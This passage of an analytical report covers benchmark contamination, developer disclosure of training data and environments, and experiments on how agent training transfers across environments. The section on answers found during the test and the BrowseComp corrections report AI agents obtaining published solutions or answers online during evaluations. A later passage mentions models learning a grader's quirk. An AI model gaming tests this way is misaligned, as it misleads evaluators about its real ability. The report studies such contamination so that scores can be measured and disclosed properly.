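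Some of Pro's faulty tasks help models because their tests are too lenient. Even without these, OpenAI's two reviews classify 23% to 25% of the tasks as broken. A model that failed all of those would score at most about 77%, but the best score was 80.3%. So the best model must have passed some tasks whose tests or descriptions the reviewers considered unfair. It might have remembered the original code or guessed well, or the reviewers might have judged some tasks too harshly.

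Comparing two models is more useful than looking at one model's gap between Verified and Pro. If they score the same on Pro but one is 15 points ahead on Verified, the difference in difficulty between the benchmarks explains little of that lead. The leader may have had more exposure to Verified, though it may also be better at short repairs in Python. Developers can look for exposure more directly. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened Verified, Pro and a multilingual version for signs of memorisation when it tested Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores.

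### Answers found during the test

A model can also look up a public solution during the test. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from contamination of the training data. Using tasks newer than the model does not prevent it.

CAISI searched the records of its own evaluations for examples. In its runs of SWE-bench Verified, agents had internet access so they could install software. On 2 of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 downloaded a newer version of the project and read the fix. Claude Opus 4 looked through the project's stored history and found some later changes, but not the solution to its task. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges that each hide a secret string, CAISI found that GPT-5 had obtained the answer online in three cases and o3 in one. CAISI's search tool may have missed other cases.

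Looking up an answer usually leaves evidence that memory does not, such as a command that downloads the solution. An evaluator can also block the source and run the task again. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, use such comparisons to measure the effect. They ask whether the test made an answer available, whether the agent used it and whether the grader gave credit for it. The inflation is then:

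G = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

The two kinds of contamination are not always easy to tell apart. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent asked to design an efficient sorting procedure submitted a published design with no sign of having worked it out. If the agent remembered the design from training, cutting off its internet access would not have changed the result.

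Anthropic's corrections to its scores for Claude Opus 4.6 show the calculation in practice. BrowseComp, a benchmark from OpenAI, has 1,266 questions that require searching the web, so an evaluator cannot simply disconnect the model. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that a better detection system had found further cases in which Opus 4.6 reached answers in unintended ways. It corrected two scores:

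| Setting | Newly flagged answers | Correction | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 3 | Marked all 3 wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Several agents working together | 11 | Blocked the leaks and ran the 11 questions again; 8 were still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |

Both scores fell by 3/1,266, or 0.24 percentage points. On the 11 questions Anthropic reran, the score without the leaks was 8/11, or 73%, so G was 27 points. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the overall score to 85.94% and penalised the model for eight questions it could answer properly. Anthropic did not rerun the three questions in the single-agent correction, so that correction may be too harsh for the same reason.

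These corrections cover only the cases Anthropic detected, and they do not show whether Opus 4.6 had been trained on BrowseComp's questions. A model that had memorized an answer could still search the web and find a legitimate page to support it, and the record would contain nothing suspicious.

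## FrontierMath, GPQA and what developers disclose

Outsiders can find signs that a model was trained on test material, as OpenAI did when it got models to reproduce SWE-bench repairs, but a developer's own records are much more direct evidence. Readers can easily misjudge what developers disclose. OpenAI owned most of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which it announced a record score, and some people suspected that it had trained on the problems, though no good evidence of this has appeared. A German consortium published a detailed account of its training data, and an outsider found test questions in the data that the developers had overlooked.

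### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write them, and many people assumed that no AI company would see them. The facts about OpenAI's role came out in stages:

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI announced FrontierMath without mentioning OpenAI |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, where earlier models had managed about 2%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support |
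| January 2025 | After complaints on a public forum, Epoch AI staff confirmed that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions |
| Later in January 2025 | Epoch AI published the terms of ownership and access |

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI has the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the benchmark's November announcement but received only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Many of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying.

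None of this shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath. A company needs the problems and usually the answers to train on a benchmark, but it also needs them to test its own models, because it has to grade their work. Access does make training possible, though. A rival such as Google could hardly have trained on these problems unless it recovered them from its logs of Epoch AI's tests on its models. OpenAI had only its own intentions and care to keep it from training on them.

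Epoch AI had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Forum commenters urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing. A mathematician who had contributed problems replied that a written promise would not reassure him much either, since nobody could easily check it and people often train on data without noticing.

Other critics thought the agreement covered the wrong risk. A company with a few hundred very hard problems on its own computers can test many small experimental models on them and keep the training methods that do best. This selection use might help the company more than training on the problems would. A rival that has to wait for Epoch AI to test its finished model can't do this.

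An OpenAI researcher then wrote, in much more detail, that the company had not trained o1 or o3 on FrontierMath problems, on data derived from or inspired by them, or on anything aimed at the benchmark. He said OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after fixing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce. If this is true, it rules out training on the test tasks, targeted practice on similar ones, and choosing a version by its results on the benchmark. He also supported his denial with an order of events, which a colleague who knew otherwise could contradict.

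The statement is one employee's informal account, and it covers two models. OpenAI kept the problems, so readers would need a new statement for each later model. The statement was probably true of o3. OpenAI had little to gain from faking a score that Epoch AI planned to check, and FrontierMath's lead mathematician said he believed the result, though he could not vouch for it before that check.

### What the withheld solutions could show

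Epoch AI's staff at first described the held-out problems as a safeguard already in place. The lead mathematician then explained that Epoch AI was still developing the set, and according to the published terms it was being finalised. Epoch AI had therefore not yet used the set to verify anything when people were arguing about o3's score in January 2025.

A finished set would allow a simple comparison. If a model has memorised solutions, it should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds than on the others. The comparison assumes that the two groups are equally hard, and the small number of problems limits its precision. Suppose there are 250 problems in the first group and 50 in the second, and a model solves about 25% of each. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is:

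√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 6.7 points

A gap would have to be about 13 points, or two standard errors, to stand out clearly from chance. Suppose a model can solve 20% of the problems without memorisation and has also memorised 20 of the 250 solutions. It would have solved about four of those anyway, so memorisation adds 16 problems, or 6.4 points, which the comparison would usually miss. To produce a 13-point gap, the model would have to have memorised about 40 solutions, so the held-out set could expose only extensive memorisation.

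It would also miss training on similar problems, because that should raise both scores. Training on the 50 problems is still possible without the solutions. OpenAI receives the problem statements, and a company could hire mathematicians to solve them or reward a model for reaching the answer that most of its attempts agree on. There is no sign that OpenAI did either.

### GPQA questions in the training data of Soofi S

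GPQA is a test of graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. Its hardest part, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions. It still distinguishes between smaller models, but no longer between the leading ones. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, and the company has stopped running the test on new releases.

One of these is Soofi S, a German and English model from a consortium funded by the German government. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists every source of the model's training data and how many times the model went through each. It describes one source, QA-base, as English and German paraphrases of the training portions of 25 benchmarks. Training on such portions is legitimate, since benchmark makers publish them for that purpose.

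In July 2026 the researcher Elie Bakouch found that QA-base contained light rephrasings of questions from the GPQA Diamond test. The developers confirmed this by checking the program that had built the dataset. The training plan repeated QA-base for ten epochs, or complete passes.

The consortium's program took in all of GPQA because it selected data by label. GPQA has no training portion, but its makers released the questions as a single set, which Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, labels "train" by default. When Droste and colleagues checked the rest of QA-base, they found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. They had not reported scores on those three, but disclosed the problem so that nobody else would mistake the model's scores on them for ability.

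The mistake was not apparent from the scores. During the last main stage of training, which used the higher-quality data including QA-base, the GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, or from 64 correct answers to 86. Over the same stage, scores rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and by 9.0 points on a set of science and mathematics questions. The first version of the report attributed the GPQA result mainly to training data rich in reasoning, which was a plausible explanation.

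It may even be partly right. It is unknown how many of the 22 extra questions the model got right because of the leak. Nemotron 3 Nano, an NVIDIA model with the same architecture, scored 33.8%, but its training data differed in many other ways, so its score is only weak evidence that most of the gain came from the leak. Measuring the leak's effect would require repeating the final stage of training without the leaked questions. That would be expensive, because the stage used about a quarter of the training text and the full run took about 253,000 hours of computing on advanced chips.

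Soofi S answered fewer than half of the GPQA questions correctly after training on rephrasings of them, whereas the small model in *DCR* nearly mastered a test after training on its items. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for Soofi S's final stage, and a model may retain little from so small a share. A mediocre score therefore doesn't prove that a model never saw the test.

The leak also affected the consortium's headline measure, a "Capability Index" that averages results in five groups after dividing each by the best model's result. GPQA Diamond was one of the five groups. If the best score was the 50.0% of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and Soofi S would have matched Nemotron's 33.8% without the leak, the direct effect on the index was:

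(43.4 / 50.0 − 33.8 / 50.0) / 5 ≈ 0.038

That is just under 4 points on a 100-point scale. The full effect would have been slightly larger, because GPQA also counted towards the English and German averages, two of the other groups.

Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated every model's averages without them. They report that the other rankings did not change. They also withdrew two sets of results labelled "held-out", because those had included GPQA, and released a corrected QA-base. For future models, they will check each dataset against a list of permitted portions, based on what its makers originally published, and search the final training data for runs of words shared with the tests. The list addresses the cause of the problem, while the word search is a weaker safeguard because it can miss rephrased questions.

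This episode unfairly makes the consortium look worse than a company that publishes nothing. A closed developer could have made the same mistake, reported the same 43.4%, and sincerely denied training on the test. Bakouch could find the leak only because the data was public.

### What 30 developers reported

Few developers publish this much. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined what 30 developers disclosed about train-test overlap for their main models. Train-test overlap is the extent to which a benchmark's test data appears in a model's training data. For each model, they collected the developer's papers and web pages, noted the public benchmarks on which it reported results, and searched for any account of overlap. If they found none, they wrote to the developer and gave it a chance to respond.

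Only nine of the 30 gave enough information. Four of these (EleutherAI, AI2, Together AI and the BigCode project) had released their training data, so anyone could measure the overlap. Of the other five, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer had published a method with results, and Apple had described how it filtered test data out before training. Google's account of Gemini 1.5 Pro gave too little detail about its method, and the remaining 20 had published no analysis. The correspondence produced new information about three more models.

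These figures cover models with results published before September 2024, so they don't show how many developers report overlap now. The standard was also low. Zhang and colleagues checked only that a developer had published something meaningful, not that its method was good, so a developer could pass and still have missed important overlap. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed, yet it is also one of their main examples of a misleading claim. OpenAI had reported no contamination on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, but an outsider found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the older problems he tried and none of the recent ones.

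Zhang and colleagues ask developers to publish overlap statistics, their training data, or both whenever they report results on a public test. The statistics would accompany scores, as confidence intervals accompany results in other sciences. This seems a reasonable minimum, particularly because a developer could comply without releasing any data. But developers would still be checking their own work, using methods they chose themselves.

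Private tests and new tests are alternatives, but private tests leave the public dependent on whoever runs them, and new tests don't stay new for long. Benchmark makers can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files. Developers can then filter out any document that contains the string, and a model that reproduces it was probably trained on the file. However, copies of a benchmark often lack the string. A language model used to rephrase a question would normally leave it out too, so filtering for it would not have protected Soofi S.

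### Why text overlap misses environments

Most overlap statistics come from a search for shared runs of words:

overlap = test items that share a run of n words with the training data / all test items

This finds copied text but misses even a simple rewording. Here is an invented test question: "A sealed flask holds two moles of an ideal gas at 300 kelvin. What is the pressure if the volume is ten litres?" It could be reworded as: "Two moles of ideal gas are kept at 300 K in a closed 10-litre container. Find the pressure." Their longest shared run is three words, "two moles of", so a search for runs of eight or 14 words would find nothing. A model that had learned the answer to one would still have an advantage on the other.

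Reinforcement learning may leave no stored text to search for test items. Suppose a developer trains a model for thousands of simulated years in Vending-Bench, with new suppliers and prices each time. The model and the simulation produce the emails and orders during training, and the developer may never add them to its training documents. The test also has almost no fixed items to search for, because each run unfolds differently. The developer could truthfully report zero overlap even if the model had trained in the test environment more than in any other.

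Searches can cover the fixed parts of an environment, as Pi and colleagues' filter did with terminal prompts. But a new task in the same environment may use the same tools, simulated company and grader as the test without sharing any long run of words with it. To detect this, a developer has to compare the environments, including their code, task generators and grading rules.

Developers should find it fairly easy to disclose which environments they trained a model on, because their training software needs a list of them to run. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that during one phase of reinforcement learning, "we trained on all environments simultaneously", and NVIDIA also released the training recipes. If a recipe includes the list, readers can see which environments the model was trained on, which they can't learn from an overlap statistic.

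### What the law requires

Two laws require developers to describe their training data, but neither expressly requires them to name training environments. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for this summary, issued in July 2025, covers public datasets, licensed data, web scraping, user data and synthetic data. It applies to later training as well as the initial stage, but has no separate entry for reinforcement learning environments. Under the template, developers individually name only the large public datasets. QA-base made up 0.05% of one stage of training, so it would presumably not have counted as large.

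California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system, including the datasets' sources or owners and whether the developer used synthetic data. A fixed collection of tasks and answers might count as a dataset, but the term fits less well for a simulated shop that produces new events as the model acts. The law also defines training to include testing and validation, so a reader who found a benchmark in the summary could not tell whether the model was trained on it or only tested on it.

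Both laws are mainly for people who want to know whose work or personal data went into a model, so they do little to help someone interpret a benchmark score.

### What a sufficient disclosure would state

A developer could answer most questions about a score in a few lines. The entries below describe an imaginary model's result on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| What to state | Invented example | Misreading it prevents |
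|---|---|---|
| Environment and version | Terminal-Bench 2.1, with its standard harness | Applying a statement about one version to another |
| Tasks | None of the 89 test tasks appeared in any training environment | Taking "we trained in a terminal" to mean "we trained on the test" |
| Type of training | No reinforcement learning or supervised training on attempts at these tasks; web text may include discussions of them | Taking "no reinforcement learning" to mean "no training" |
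| Selection use | Run at 12 points during training, but the final version was chosen by other tests | Treating a score used for selection as an independent result |
| Similar environments | About 4,000 generated terminal tasks, using the same harness | Mistaking a trained skill for ability that came from elsewhere |
| Overlap check | A search for shared runs of 14 words, then a language model's search for reworded tasks; 31 training tasks removed | Assuming that a word search also found paraphrases |
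| Verification | A named outside assessor read the list of training environments | Mistaking the developer's word for independent confirmation |

The statement about o3 and FrontierMath covered much of this, including selection and similar data, but did not name an outside verifier. DeepSeek's statement about tool-use benchmarks did not rule out supervised training, and Anthropic's account of Opus 4.7 did not name any environment. All three are still more useful than no disclosure.

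The entry on similar environments is probably the least common and the most valuable, because developers are much more likely to train a model on environments that resemble a test than to train it deliberately on the test's tasks.

Some developers already publish parts of such a statement. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 evaluation datasets* is a public list of benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, whose questions should be removed from the data for the later stages of training. It specifies which part of each benchmark to compare. A list like this shows what the developer intended to check, but not whether anyone ran the check or what they found.

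### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this. A list of environments would show competitors what a company is trying to teach its next model, and they could copy it. Suppliers may have sold an environment on terms that forbid disclosure. Publishing an environment's tasks can also ruin it as a test for other models.

Licences also limit what even developers committed to openness can disclose. The Soofi S consortium trained its model partly on Genios, a commercial archive of 193 million German newspaper and trade-press articles that it has no right to republish. Genios made up 1.3% of the first-stage data. Droste and colleagues report the archive's size and share but do not release the text, and they acknowledge that their openness falls short here.

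These reasons apply much more strongly to the contents of an environment than to a statement about a public benchmark. A company tells competitors almost nothing by saying whether it trained on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench. The entry on similar environments would reveal more, but a company could describe the kind of environment publicly and give the names to an assessor in confidence. Keeping the FrontierMath problems secret protected the test, but hiding OpenAI's access only prevented readers and contributors from judging that access.

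### From a bare denial to inspection

The value of a disclosure also depends on how it could be checked. From weakest to strongest, the main forms of proof are:

1. A bare denial, such as "we did not train on the test". The Soofi S team could have given one in good faith and been wrong, and Anthropic had to correct its own account of which ARC-AGI puzzles Opus 4.5 had trained on.
2. A detailed denial that names the type of training and explains how the developer knows, like the statement about o3. Specific claims are easier for insiders to contradict.
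3. Published overlap statistics with the method. These show that someone looked, but readers have to trust the developer's search, and it may miss paraphrases and environments.
4. A comparison by outsiders on held-out tasks. The developer cannot easily influence the result, but it reveals training only indirectly and only when the effect is large.
5. Inspection of the training data and list of environments by outsiders who can publish what they find.
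6. Published data, environments and training settings that anyone can examine.

Whether publication or inspection gives stronger proof is debatable. Publication lets many people search for mistakes that a small team of inspectors might overlook, which is how the GPQA leak came to light. Inspectors can examine licensed or confidential material and check that the published files are the ones the developer used. Combining both would give the strongest proof.

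Repeating a test, as Epoch AI does with GPQA Diamond to check developers' reported scores, cannot replace any of these, because a model that has memorised the questions will do well whoever runs the test.

Private assurances to an evaluator are stronger evidence than a detailed denial but weaker than an inspection. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company a list of questions about the model and its training. An evaluator can ask about things a public statement leaves out, but it still relies on the company's word unless it can see the records.

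Two developers have since given outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently.

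Such access could allow the kind of inspection that closed models have lacked, but an assessor working inside a company might spend months studying a model's behaviour without looking at its training data or the list of its training environments. Unless the scope of an assessment expressly includes both, readers should not assume that anyone has compared them with the benchmarks. OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication, and it may well consider the name of a training environment confidential.

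## Experiments in which the training environment is known

Researchers can avoid relying on a developer's disclosures by training an open-weight model in an environment they choose and testing it before and after. These experiments measure how much training raises the score in that environment and how much of the gain appears in environments where the model never trained. The score usually rises much more in the training environment than in the others.

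### Five environments, one at a time

In March 2026, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* reported on two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, trained in five text environments. In WebShop the model buys a product that matches a customer's description, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts items as in Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it finds and moves objects in a grid world.

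The researchers trained a separate copy of each model in each environment by reinforcement learning. They then tested every copy in all five environments, on tasks set aside for testing. WebShop, for instance, had 3,930 training tasks and 200 test tasks. Each score is an average over eight attempts per task. These are the results for the larger model, with the score in the training environment in bold:

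| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

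On average, the larger model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3 points, respectively. Training helped somewhat in other environments, where 15 of the larger model's 20 scores rose, but the score of 92 in ALFWorld is a poor measure of general skill.

Gains also varied widely around this average. The copy trained in SearchQA gained more in WebShop (18 points) than in SearchQA itself (15 points). Before training, the model often pasted a customer's whole request into the shop's search box. Practice at looking up answers taught it to search for the key details, which also works in a shop. Training in WebShop, however, raised the SearchQA score by only 2 points.

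Training in BabyAI cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. According to the researchers, the model came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training. Chance differences between training runs may account for some of these changes.

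The models had much less trouble with new tasks in a familiar environment, even when the tasks were harder. The researchers divided each environment's tasks by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded at them. Training that model only on the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that training in one environment lowered scores in the others, rather than raising them slightly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) or SciWorld (a simulated laboratory), and repeated each experiment three times. The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they first trained it to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld and some of its own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. From that starting point, reinforcement learning in one environment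 raised the score there by 20 to 61 points and lowered the score in every other environment, by 4.4 points on average.

The preliminary imitation does not explain this experiment's losses, because a version of the model without it lost even more in ALFWorld after training in WebShop, falling from 25.8% to 10.8%. The two groups used different models and settings, and nobody has isolated which difference determines whether the side effects are good or bad. Both found changes of tens of points in the training environment and, on average, a few points up or down in the others.

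Surface resemblance was a poor guide to transfer. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, but training in ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score from 18% to 10%, while training on the abstract Sokoban puzzles lowered it only to 13%. Liu and colleagues suspect that training does less harm to performance elsewhere when the environment displays more information and requires longer plans. To test the effect of displaying more information, they added irrelevant text to what the model saw during training, such as a description of a monitor showing a shopping page. After WebShop training with such distractions, the model scored 25.8% in ALFWorld, compared with 17.0% without them. Four environments are too few to establish a general rule, but the experiment shows that two developers could both train in WebShop and get models that perform noticeably differently in other environments.

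### Several environments, in turn or together

The Qwen2.5 study also trained copies of the 7B model in two environments in sequence, covering all 20 ordered pairs. A copy trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly higher than a copy trained only there, and kept almost all of its WebShop score. TextCraft scores were less durable, falling by 4 to 9 points when the model was then trained in another environment.

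Training in a second environment did little to improve scores in the three remaining environments. Averaging the scores in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* over all 20 pairs of training environments gives a gain of 3.8 points in untrained environments, compared with 3.4 points after training in one. The order of training could matter more than adding a second environment. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, while one trained in the opposite order scored 25.0, below the untrained model's 33.6.

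Finally, the researchers trained models in all five environments, either in sequence or on a random mixture of tasks. The two methods gave similar final scores, although skill in ALFWorld and SearchQA faded more over a long sequence. A developer can therefore build one model that does well in many environments. But because these models trained in all five environments, the comparison measures how well they keep their skills, not how well they would do in an environment they hadn't trained in.

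### From more levels to more environments

Five environments may be too few. In earlier research on games, Cobbe and colleagues found with CoinRun that agents did better on new levels after training on thousands of others. Procgen, a benchmark that Cobbe and other researchers published in 2020, extended this design to a collection of games, and the gap in performance between familiar and new levels again shrank as the researchers added training levels. Unlike a memorised route, a habit such as jumping over obstacles works on every level.

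*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes a closely similar experiment with language models. The models were trained to answer questions by searching through the facts of an invented world, then tested in another world of the same size with entirely different facts. They scored as well in the new world as in the old one. They could not have memorised the new facts, so they had learned how to search. The experiment does not show whether they would search well with a different tool or for a different purpose.

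Researchers sometimes train and test a model on the same tasks. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) reports doing this with 100 requests to check that the reward could teach the models anything at all. Accuracy per turn rose by 14% to 17%. The researchers tested generalisation in a separate experiment, where the training tasks differed from the test tasks.

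For language models, the equivalent of adding levels may be adding whole environments. *RLVE* (2025) compares models trained on smaller and larger collections of environments that generate reasoning problems and check the answers. Models trained on more environments did better on 50 environments kept out of training. Since one environment can generate unlimited problems, *RLVE* concludes that more data alone is not enough and that variety between environments matters. It cites Procgen as a precedent.

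*Agent-World* (2026) reports that as the number of training environments rose from none to 1,978, the average score on parts of three outside tool-use benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 500 environments, with smaller gains after that. The web search score rose from 7% to 47%, but because it started so low, the increase may partly reflect learning how to operate the tools. Still, the average gain of about 20 points is far more than the Qwen2.5 models gained outside their single training environments. The comparison is loose, because the *Agent-World* models were trained and tested on tool use, while a model that moves from BabyAI to WebShop faces a different kind of task.

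### Larger models and outside benchmarks

Small models might transfer skills badly just because they are small. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion weights on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages. They first trained it to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, then used reinforcement learning. None of the tasks involved software engineering.

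| Test | Relation to the training | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 office tasks held out | Same environment, other tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Some of the same tools | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
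| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

The gains are largest on the tests most similar to the training tasks. The model gained 17.5 points on 40 tasks it had never seen, but Mehta and colleagues explain that this cannot show transfer, because the held-out tasks share their tools, templates and grading style with the training tasks. A model that has learned a quirk of the grader will score higher on both.

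The gains on software tests are more persuasive evidence of transfer. The model also ran a formal test of its own work in 73% of its attempts at SWE-bench Pro, up from 38%. But the evidence comes from a single training run, and the gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is two or three tasks. The training reward also gave some credit for using tools and finishing normally, even in attempts that mostly failed, so part of the improvement may come from a greater willingness to try. Performance got worse over a second and third pass through the same 363 training tasks, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting.

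The same company, Surge AI, then trained a much larger model, the trillion-weight Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*). The model had to change an existing software project in 1,000 of the tasks and work in a terminal in the other 700. The reward was the share of required checks that the result passed, but in the project tasks it dropped to zero if the change broke anything that had worked before. The researchers compared the training tasks with six outside benchmarks and found no overlap.

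Scores rose on all six benchmarks. The model went from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-Marathon, whose tasks can take hours, it went from 1 success in 20 to 5 in 20. Four of the benchmarks did not exist when Surge AI collected its tasks. The improvement over all the independent sets of tasks is much too large to be due to chance, but individual scores are imprecise, and two measurements of the original model on one benchmark, DeepSWE, differed by 4.5 points.

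This is good evidence that a large model can apply skills learned in training to new benchmarks and unfamiliar harnesses. To see what the model had learned, the researchers compared its attempts before and after training. In one task, the original model built nearly all of a requested feature but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model followed the specification and passed every test. The researchers conclude that training taught "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge. But they mainly read attempts at tasks the model could solve only after training, and this selection would make the improvement in its habits look more consistent than it was.

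All six benchmarks test coding, and the training tasks imitate the formats of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. The experiment therefore shows transfer within coding but does not measure whether the model became better or worse at customer service or household chores. As in Pi and colleagues' experiment, the Terminal-Bench score rose substantially even though the model had not practiced on the test tasks.

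Broad training in artificial environments need not damage other abilities. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training in the 1,000 artificial tool-use environments introduced in *Agent World Model*. Scores rose by 7.8 and 9.8 points on two outside tests of agents, while scores on mathematics, science, coding and following instructions held steady or rose modestly. All these experiments measure success at tasks, so they don't show whether honest behaviour carries over in the same way.

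### Equal preparation for every model

Training on the test task means training a model on material of the same kind as a benchmark's, such as other multiple-choice questions, without using the test items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) consider this legitimate, and in any case unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons between models. A reader comparing two commercial models usually does not know how much of this training either has had, and they found a way to compare models without that information.

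They collected 56 base models, which are models that have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion weights. The two main tests were MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions about many subjects, and GSM8K, which sets school mathematics problems. The researchers divided the models at November 2023, around the time when developers began to report practices such as adding instructions and answers to the initial training text. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

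accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computing used in the initial training, and r is the score from guessing. A model does no better than guessing until C passes the threshold c, after which its accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of C, at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how far newer models lead older ones trained with the same amount of computing. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

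Next, they fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further) on the same material for each test: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved greatly and newer ones only slightly. The difference between the two groups shrank to about half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero.

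After fine-tuning, models trained with more computing power still scored higher, and computing power predicted the scores more accurately than before. The researchers also deliberately created a gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models, which gave the copies a lead over the originals of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When both groups then received the same further training, the lead almost disappeared.

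Another experiment separates the effect of practice from that of leaked questions. It used two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) and HellaSwag. Newer models had no clear lead over older ones when the researchers took as the answer the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the text. When they listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Both formats used the same questions, so memorisation is unlikely to explain this lead. The newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and giving all the models the same fine-tuning reduced the lead to about a point.

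The adjustment also made emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, look less sudden. Without fine-tuning, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² computing operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, 23 times less, and accuracy rose much more smoothly with scale. Part of the apparent jump had come from small models that could not yet handle the test's format, so an ability that seems to need a huge model may appear in a smaller one after some practice.

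The method doesn't always close the gap. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, newer models led by 3.6 points before fine-tuning and 2.4 after it. On the hardest problems of the mathematics benchmark MATH, the lead fell from 1.6 points to 1.3. Newer models may be truly better at these tests, or the practice material may have been a poor match for them. The second explanation has some support, because most of the practice questions had four options, and the gap on MMLU Pro was no longer statistically significant once the researchers cut each question to four options.

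*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a version that needs no separate training set, for cases where suitable practice material is unavailable. It trains each model on one example from the benchmark, then uses reinforcement learning on the remaining test questions. After this training, model rankings on two related mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed more closely. Because this version deliberately exposes every model to the test, it is suitable for comparing models but not for judging how any of them handles unseen questions.

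### How equal practice can reverse a ranking

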